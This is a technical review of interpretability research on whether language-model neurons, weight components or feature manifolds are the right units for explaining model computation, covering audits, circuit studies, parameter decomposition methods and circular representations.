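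Some neurons still have triggers that look unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one theme during training and then extends to others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers would look like an arbitrary pair to someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training, but "diy" connects them.

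If superposition is the explanation, the things that activate a neuron should be unrelated, because things that rarely occur together interfere least, whereas if recursive generalization is the explanation, they should be related in some way. But people are good at inventing connections after the fact, and could find a V shape, for example, in many pairs of objects. Following a neuron through training is a better check, because we can observe the order in which its triggers appear.

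### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata gives preliminary figures from audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

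The change from 1.7% to 90% is enormous, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. The models are different, the tools are better, and the standard has moved. Cammarata is open about how much the newer figure depends on choices:

- **How weak an activation counts.** A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations gives it more jobs, although related ones.
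- **How to define "strong".** A researcher can take a top percentage of a neuron's activations, or everything above some fraction of its maximum. These can be very different sets of text.
- **What counts as one thing.** Closely related idioms in two languages might be one job or two.
- **Where the tool looks.** Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The tool had looked only at the preceding text, so it missed the connection.

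The claim that 90% of poles have one job is also weaker than the claim that 90% of neurons do, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have a single job on each side, and many of those would have two jobs in total. Counting poles is still reasonable for gated neurons, since later layers can use the sign to distinguish the two jobs.

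In the small sets he examined more closely, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He cares more about whether neurons are arbitrary mixtures than about the exact percentage, and he is probably right to, because the superposition hypothesis predicts that a neuron's jobs will be unrelated but doesn't predict how many it will have.

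Newsroom America also reports two sceptical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay gave outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Hilton could be right even if all of Cammarata's percentages are correct, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how millions of them work together.

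### Testing the neurons of one model

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed it in November 2026 with a technical study of one open mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one further expert is always on.

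They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the rest to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. This removed 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations and raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Neurons seem least like real units when they activate weakly, because a neuron for one thing also responds faintly to hundreds of others. If the model hardly depends on these weak activations, a description of the neuron can leave them out without losing much. But average loss can hide damage to rare abilities, so a low average loss without the weak activations doesn't show that they never matter.

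Next they looked at what each neuron does when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons had driven each activation and which later ones used the output. They then grouped cases with similar connections into modes, rather than sorting the texts by topic, because texts with little in common on the surface can activate a neuron for the same reason. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

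Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as a baseline. This matters because an automated method that clusters and summarizes examples might find one coherent theme in almost anything. A small number of modes is evidence that neurons are the units only to the extent that random directions have more.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description can be too broad and still score well. For example, "places in the American West" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because random text seldom mentions Utah.

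The simulation test was harder. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that another model had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. In the range of strong activations, this recovered 73% of the repairable damage, which an incorrect description would be unlikely to do. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which suggests they had found what the neurons respond to and not just a topic that often accompanies it.

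### Do other models need so few neurons?

These sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, 17 of them dense (without experts). The test measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every dense family, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

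But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose anyway.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
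| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The third column is discouraging for anyone hoping to understand a large model neuron by neuron. But it provides little evidence about superposition, because the number of active neurons in a layer doesn't determine whether each one responds to one thing or to several unrelated things. The post's title claims more than the measurements support, though the text only addresses whether models are clean in the sense of being sparse.

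The group also found that the figure for Goodfire's model depends on how one counts. If the count includes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If one ranks all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, it needs 12% to stay within the same loss.

A more serious objection is that the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If one expert received mostly punctuation, all its neurons would appear to specialize in punctuation, whatever they computed. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens.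 inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the objection may not apply there.

*The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well a few neurons can detect a given property, and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The difference was larger when the router chose a smaller fraction of the experts. The paper attributes this to pressure from sparse routing during training. A router that sorts tokens more finely could produce some of the same pattern, so the clustering check is worth running on more models.

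### Circuits made of neurons

The sparsity of a whole layer gives no information about a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues, of Stanford and the research organization Transluce, looked for circuits of neurons behind specific tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", and the reverse if the subject is "athletes".

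Researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested a circuit made of the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs. They first fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and checked whether the model still chose the right verb. Then they fixed only the circuit's neurons at their averages and checked whether the preference disappeared. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder latents were no smaller.

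Earlier studies had reported that latents gave much smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. First, those studies compared the latents with the single entries of the MLP layer's output, which are no more likely to mean anything than those of the residual stream. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the studies used a less accurate method of estimating each unit's contribution, and replacing it with RelP closed the remaining gap.

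So people had rejected neurons partly because of an unfair comparison. But the agreement test only requires that the 100 neurons affect the verb, even if none of them is understandable.

To study what the neurons mean, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They took their neuron descriptions from an earlier Transluce project, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covered every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A model trained for the purpose wrote the descriptions, and on automated measures they were about as good as a human expert's. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large effect. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Anthropic's researchers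 had found in a different model with a trained dictionary, and changing most of the groups altered the answer as expected.

Two methods gave the same outline on two models, which is striking, but the researchers already knew that outline when they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and another 234 neurons also mattered. Some of the labels are imprecise. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group responds to words ending in "un". The second neuron could well help to produce "Austin" among many other words, but then a combination of neurons, rather than any one of them, performs the step "say Austin".

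The connections are harder to interpret than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons for the agreement task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and think researchers will need a principled way to group them.

### Reading what a neuron writes

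Most descriptions of neurons, including Choi and colleagues', are about the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap instead examined what neurons add to the residual stream. The "John" neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its only effect on the output is to make "John" more likely.

To read an output vector as words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments that an AI model largely ran and wrote up, gives a simple account of how it works. While the model reads a text, one nudges the residual stream at some layer and records how the stream at the final layer moves in response. Averaging these responses over many texts and positions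 gives a matrix J, which converts a small change at the chosen layer into its typical effect at the end. The unembedding U then turns that effect into a score for each token:

scores = U J v

Suppose J maps a neuron's output vector v to a change of (0.5, 0.1) at the final layer. If the unembedding rows are (4, 0) for "John" and (0, 2) for "boat", the scores are 2 and 0.2, so the neuron counts as promoting "John" under the lens.

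Shone and Dunlap used the lens to revisit three objections to studying neurons. The most important is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If a layer's features were spread over many shared neurons, we would expect each neuron's output vector to blend directions for unrelated things, but they mostly didn't find such blends.

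Another objection is that a model seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

They also examined the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. They agreed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. In a companion study of uses in safety work, they found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods.

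The accuracy of the 1% figure depends on the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the concepts it finds as a small set on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A neuron might promote one word and also perform an operation that corresponds to no word, and the lens would show only the word. The matrix is also an average, so it depends on the texts used to compute it. Anthropic reports that some positions in a text add so much noise that they corrupt the average, and has released a version that mostly discards them. Repeating the count with that version would show whether the 1% figure changes.

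### Packing in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors's view is consistent with much of this evidence but doesn't give up superposition altogether. In a well-trained model working near its full capacity, she expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons.

One of Linsefors's reasons is that packing is more necessary in the stream, which has to carry the results of every layer. Another is that packing both the stream and the neurons would cause too much interference between features. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this would probably not be worthwhile. She also points to a method of splitting up the weights, covered in the next section, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This evidence depends on the method being reliable.

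Evidence from toy models that networks can compute more functions than they have neurons is now more mixed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a small network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs that also changed its training targets, and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. This result doesn't overturn the absolute-value experiment by Elhage and colleagues, which used a different set-up.

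A language model could know more facts than it has neurons, even without superposition, by representing each fact as a combination of simpler properties. Twenty neurons, active three at a time, can form 1,140 combinations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of compositional representation as one way neurons can look polysemantic without superposition. This explanation fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons behind a fact represent related concepts.

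Finding a fact spread over twenty neurons doesn't favour either view, because a packed code also uses combinations of neurons. The views differ on whether each neuron's part makes sense on its own. A neuron that helps to recall Austin supports composition if it stands for Texas, but packing if it stands for citations and Korean text in other contexts.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence for superposition among neurons would be a circuit in which a feature is spread over neurons with unrelated functions and a later neuron's weights recover it from their combination. Cammarata says nobody has found such a circuit since the car and the dogs. The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues comes fairly close, since its direction was spread over many neurons. But the neuron that matched it best responded to several non-English languages, which Cammarata would also expect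 of a small network whose neurons cover broad categories. Deciding between the two readings would require checking whether the other neurons involved also had functions related to Arabic script.

The claim that a neuron's triggers are related needs a blind test. Researchers could take pairs of texts that strongly activate the same neuron, mix them with pairs that activate different neurons, and ask people who don't know which is which to judge whether each pair is related. The difference between the two sets would show how much of the relatedness comes from the neurons and how much people read into the texts. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% figure.

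Researchers should also run the same tests on neurons, latents and random directions in the same model. Arora and colleagues ask that every new dictionary method be compared with neurons, a comparison that recent work on circuits has mostly left out. A dictionary that predicted behaviour much better than the neurons would be worth training, even if most neurons had a single function.

The choice of text could also change the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that a theory is valuable when it predicts what happens in unfamiliar situations, and suggested testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A neuron might do one job on ordinary web pages and another on jailbreaks, and for safety,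 people most need to know what it does on jailbreaks.

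## The case for looking in the weights

The choice of text can change which units a method finds as well as how people describe them. Activations depend on both the network and its input, so a dictionary trained on them reflects both. For example, dictionaries trained on web text mostly lacked the refusal latent, even though the model's weights were the same whichever text was used.

Some researchers conclude that we should look for the units in the weights instead. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that decomposing activations is likely to give "features of the activations, not features of the model". Suppose a layer's activations carry the colour and shape of an object, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. A dictionary could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two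 active at a time. It could also use nine latents for combinations such as "red square", with one active at a time. Both would rebuild the activations perfectly, but a sparsity penalty favours the nine because fewer are active at once. Whether the model treats colour and shape separately depends on the weights of later layers, so it can't be determined from this layer's activations. The argument is suggestive rather than conclusive, which was acknowledged in a reply to a commenter on the post and given as the reason the title says "may be doomed" instead of "is doomed".

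Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and their colleagues, first at Apollo and later at Goodfire, have spent several years developing an alternative. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that "gradient descent iteratively etches a neural network's mechanisms into its parameter vector", the full list of its weights. Goodfire's *VPD explainer* adds that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

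### The shortest description

Braun and colleagues choose between ways of dividing up the weights using the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of something is the shortest. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but they think it is longer than necessary. They look for parameter components that add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each should be simple, which they measure mainly by its rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

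A small example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a weight matrix receives two numbers, one for whether a text is about a city and one for whether it is in French, and feeds two neurons:

| | City | French |
|---|---|---|
| Into neuron 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Into neuron 2 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who reads this matrix neuron by neuron goes along the rows, and finds two neurons that each respond to a mixture of cities and French. Going down the columns gives two components that don't mix them. With a semicolon between rows:

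(3, 1; 1, 2) = (3, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 2)

On an English text about a city, the input is (1, 0) and the full matrix sends (3, 1) to the neurons. The city component also sends (3, 1). The French component sends (0, 0), so removing all or half of it changes nothing. Dividing the matrix by rows also gives two rank-one components that add up to the original matrix. But on this text one sends (3, 0) and the other sends (0, 1), so removing either one changes what the neurons receive.

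| How one divides the matrix | Components needed on this text | Their total rank |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 2 |
| By neuron | 2 | 2 |
| By column | 1 | 1 |

The division by column gives the shortest description. In a real model, the two properties would be directions in the residual stream rather than separate numbers, and the method would have to find those directions.

### From attributions to random masks

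The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the components that contribute most and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. Two penalties push the components to add up to the original weights and to have low rank.

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was a toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues had studied, with five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has rank two, so a standard method like singular value decomposition would return at most two components. APD found five, one for each feature. These components had almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too small. In another network, with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each of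 100 functions. That network's advantage later turned out to come from an accidental mixing of its inputs, so it is now less clear that the network had 100 separate mechanisms.

APD was impractical for much larger networks because every component took as much memory as the whole network. It also needed a lot of tuning, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components should be active.

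In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced memory use by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one components. They call these "subcomponents" because a complete mechanism may need several of them. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one component of it takes 3,840 numbers to store. A matrix can have more components than its rank, so the method can still separate mechanisms that overlap.

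Small trained networks replaced the gradient estimates. They predict each component's causal importance g on each input, from 0 if the model can do without the component to 1 if it can't. During training, the method multiplies each component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full, and one with g = 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 up. Training adjusts the components so that the masked network still gives the original output, and a penalty on g pushes it to treat as many components as possible as unimportant.

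A worthless decomposition could pass the simpler test of removing all the unimportant components at once, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains. It could have one component for every text in the training data, designed to give the right output on that text and marked as unimportant on all the others. This would be a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. Random masking rules it out by partly switching on the components made for other texts, which would spoil the output.

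### Ten thousand components of a language model

The 2026 paper introduced the current version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a whole language model. Random masks rarely find the most damaging combination of removals, so VPD also searches for the masks that change the output most and trains the components to withstand them. It also penalizes components that matter on very many tokens, because a single rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms.

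The model was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, 205 of them mattered for each token. Linsefors, a co-author, uses counts from this method to argue against superposition among MLP neurons.

With every component at full strength, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the components marked as important on each token, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. That is a large loss of ability, but the GPT-4 dictionary with 16 million latents did slightly worse on the same measure, at 10%, even though it replaced only one layer.

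VPD can also divide up attention layers, where several heads may jointly perform one function. In the model's second layer, one query component and one key component are important on nearly every token, and both have weights in several heads. Together they make those heads attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly.

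They then traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. About 150 components contributed. One of the two strongest routes carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost", through the last attention layer. Removing the final component on this route made "his" the top prediction. The other route responds to the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun.

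Six components from these two routes were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the researchers used the search to set how strongly the other components were switched on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. A study that identifies a circuit by switching off everything else and checking that the answer survives may therefore miss part of the circuit.

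The same analysis of "The prince lost" found six components that predict "his". The ones that carry information from "prince" also respond in female contexts, though less often. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with these six, the model predicted "his". The model's default seems to be "his", which a matching pair of latents labeled "male" and "female" would not suggest.

### Cost, tuning and repeatability

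A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, while Cammarata reports audits of neurons in models with up to trillions. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The compute it requires is a reason for doubt. VPD uses a single large transformer to predict the importance of every component. Going by its published dimensions, that transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

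The components, and how cleanly they separate, also depend partly on settings that researchers choose. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly. If it is too low, too many components are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too weak a penalty on frequent use tends to produce fewer components, each doing several unrelated jobs.

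The components also don't fully pass the test they were trained on. The researchers removed supposedly unimportant components and measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. A 20-step search for damaging removals reached 0.83, and a 320-step search reached 40, which means the model's predictions were ruined. The team replies that no decomposition should have to withstand an unlimited search. A network in superposition may contain many idle circuits that each add a little noise, which normally mostly cancels out. A long enough search can remove the circuits that push the output one way and keep those that push it the other way, which would ruin the predictions even if the decomposition were correct. This is a fair point, but the team doesn't know how much robustness is enough, so nobody can yet say whether these components have it.

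The hardest result for the view is that repeating the decomposition with different random starts produces different components. When each component was matched with the most similar one from another run, the average similarity was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means that two components point the same way and untrained components score 0.01. The directions that components write to were more similar, at 0.48. Transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce what an MLP layer does, scored 0.81 when trained in the usual way, but only 0.44 when trained, like VPD, to match the model's final output.

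Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than getting the same components each time. They may be right, but part of the appeal of looking in the weights was the idea that training had put a definite set of mechanisms there, and accepting their suggestion means giving up that idea.

The number of components VPD uses varies less between runs than the components themselves. Larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting, and the transcoders' count of active latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 components (counted slightly differently from above), whether the researchers allowed it half as many as in the main run or four times as many. They also report that only 2.7% of the components in the smallest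 run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% of the latents in one set of transcoders. That comparison overstates VPD's advantage, because components from different runs rarely match at all.

VPD also has an advantage over transcoders trained to match the final output. Those transcoders did well when tested as they had been trained, but up to 20 times worse when the test changed whether each one received the original activations or activations already altered by the others. They had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD's results hardly changed, which is good evidence that its components stay closer to the model's own computation.

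### How much still depends on the text

Parameter decomposition doesn't escape the influence of data, because a component's importance is always its importance on some text. In the city example, suppose that every text were both about a city and in French, so that the input was always (1, 1). One could then divide the same matrix differently:

(3, 1; 1, 2) = (2, 2; 1.5, 1.5) + (1, −1; −0.5, 0.5)

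The first component sends (4, 3) to the neurons, exactly as the full matrix does, and the second always sends (0, 0). Although the weights haven't changed, their shortest description is now a single rank-one component that doesn't distinguish cities from French.

Using the model's own training text is sensible because training changes a weight matrix only along directions that occur in that matrix's inputs. Even on that text, the method relies on different mechanisms being used at different times. A commenter in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were used on every token.

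### From components to features

Braun and colleagues treat a parameter component as a step in the network's computation rather than a representation of something in the input. They propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A network would then have a "cat or car" feature only if it had a mechanism dedicated to that combination. This definition is clearer than the usual ones, but its value depends on how well the decomposition identifies the network's mechanisms.

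Labeling a component also requires deciding what counts as activating it. One query component responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seem". But it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because a matching key component responds only then. The query component therefore represents linking verbs if judged by its response, but phrases like "there is" if judged by its effect on the output. People who label components need to state which measure they used.

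Many components have recognizable themes. In a test where a language model had to pick which of five texts didn't belong, components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored weak importance values. Other components are mixed. For example, the route from "princess" to "her" passes through a component that responds to women's names and also to some scientific writing. A few components have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their reading is positive or negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

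Editing a component tests whether its label is a good guide to what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output direction of one that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects, though the researchers had deliberately picked an easy case. A conventional method trained on 947 examples got the same result with fewer side effects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small project with the same model, reports better results after limiting training to the one component whose label mentioned only German.

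A feature with more than one dimension would need several rank-one components, so researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues again use description length to decide. Naming one item out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so naming two components that always matter together takes 26.6 bits if they are separate and 13.3 if they form a group. Grouping components that seldom matter together makes the description longer, because it then has to include both whenever either is needed. The team hasn't tuned this step carefully and seldom used the groups. The method also considers only components that matter on the same token, so it could miss the connection between the query and key components of an induction head, which may matter on different tokens.

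## The case for curves and surfaces instead of single directions

A neuron, a latent in an ordinary dictionary and a rank-one parameter component each write along one direction. Some researchers think many features are shapes that span two or more dimensions, which a list of separate directions cuts into pieces. They call such a shape a feature manifold, a curve or surface that the activations lie on or near.

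The days of the week are the standard example. Suppose a model places them in order around a circle, 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. Adding two days is then a turn of 102.9 degrees, whatever the starting day, and a single matrix can perform it. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, so the turn takes it to 360 degrees, which is Monday again.

If the model stored the days as the numbers 1 to 7 along one direction, two days after Saturday would be 8, and a later step would have to turn that into 1. Seven directions at right angles would avoid the problem, but they would take up seven dimensions, and Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

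### Circles in language models

Some pairs of numbers that appear together are just two separate one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no shift or rotation of its axes splits it into parts that are independent of each other or that never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place would probably split into two ordinary features. A unit circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second has to be 0. Real activations never fit the definition exactly, so the researchers measured how closely they fit.

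To find such features, they grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes these formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

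They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the part of the activation outside the circle's plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Later layers evidently use the circle to determine the day. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

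*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers rather than by turning the circle. Asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers inserted the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the activation from the August question into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The circle of months appears at the final token only several layers after the model has combined the two numbers.

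The model still uses circles to compute the sum, but these circles represent ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the period-10 circle, 14 is at the same angle as 4. Just 28 neurons in one layer do most of this computation, and removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster writes to the circle for one period. Someone who regards neurons as the units could accept all of this, since the circles describe what groups of neurons compute together.

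### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The most detailed account of a model using a curve concerns line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends, even though it isn't given the lengths of its tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Counting the space before the next word, "tin" would fit by bringing the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line.

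The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the count is represented along a single direction. Along one direction, neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart unless the largest counts had enormous activations. A separate direction for each count would use 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while using far fewer dimensions.

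The model uses these six dimensions. Removing them made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the activation in them with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

The model also needs the line width, which it represents on a second curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head then compares the two curves. Its query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the line is nearly full.

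A simplified version with circles shows why curves make this possible. If a count of i is at 2i degrees, a width of k is at 2k degrees, and the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees, their dot product is cos(2k − 2i − 10°), which is highest when k − i is 5, whatever the width. If the count and the width were each a number along one direction, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

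One such head can't measure the remaining space, because its output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and later layers compare the result with the length of the next word. The researchers also used their account to make the model err. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line break, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

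The team found this with the help of a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten of which track the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two latents are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The ten latents rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues consider the latents and the curve two descriptions of the same thing, but think that using only the latents adds extra pieces and connections to the explanation, which they call a "complexity tax". They also report that their early attempts without a dictionary went badly because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

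Other models don't always have such clear curves. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examined four ordered quantities, such as indentation and the depth of nested brackets, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Curves tiled by latents appeared when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract a meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

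### What a dictionary does to a curve

Two latents at right angles can describe a plane if their activations can be negative. Activations in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so covering a whole circle takes at least three latents. The L1 penalty encourages training to use many more. Suppose the latents' directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs a point halfway between two neighbours that are an angle δ apart. Each of the two needs an activation of 1/(2 cos(δ/2)), for a total of 1/cos(δ/2). The L1 penalty is proportional to this total, which falls as δ shrinks.

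| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Total activation halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

All three dictionaries can rebuild the circle perfectly, but the larger ones incur a smaller penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on a circle and found this kind of tiling. As the number of latents grew, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss was still falling slightly with dozens of latents.

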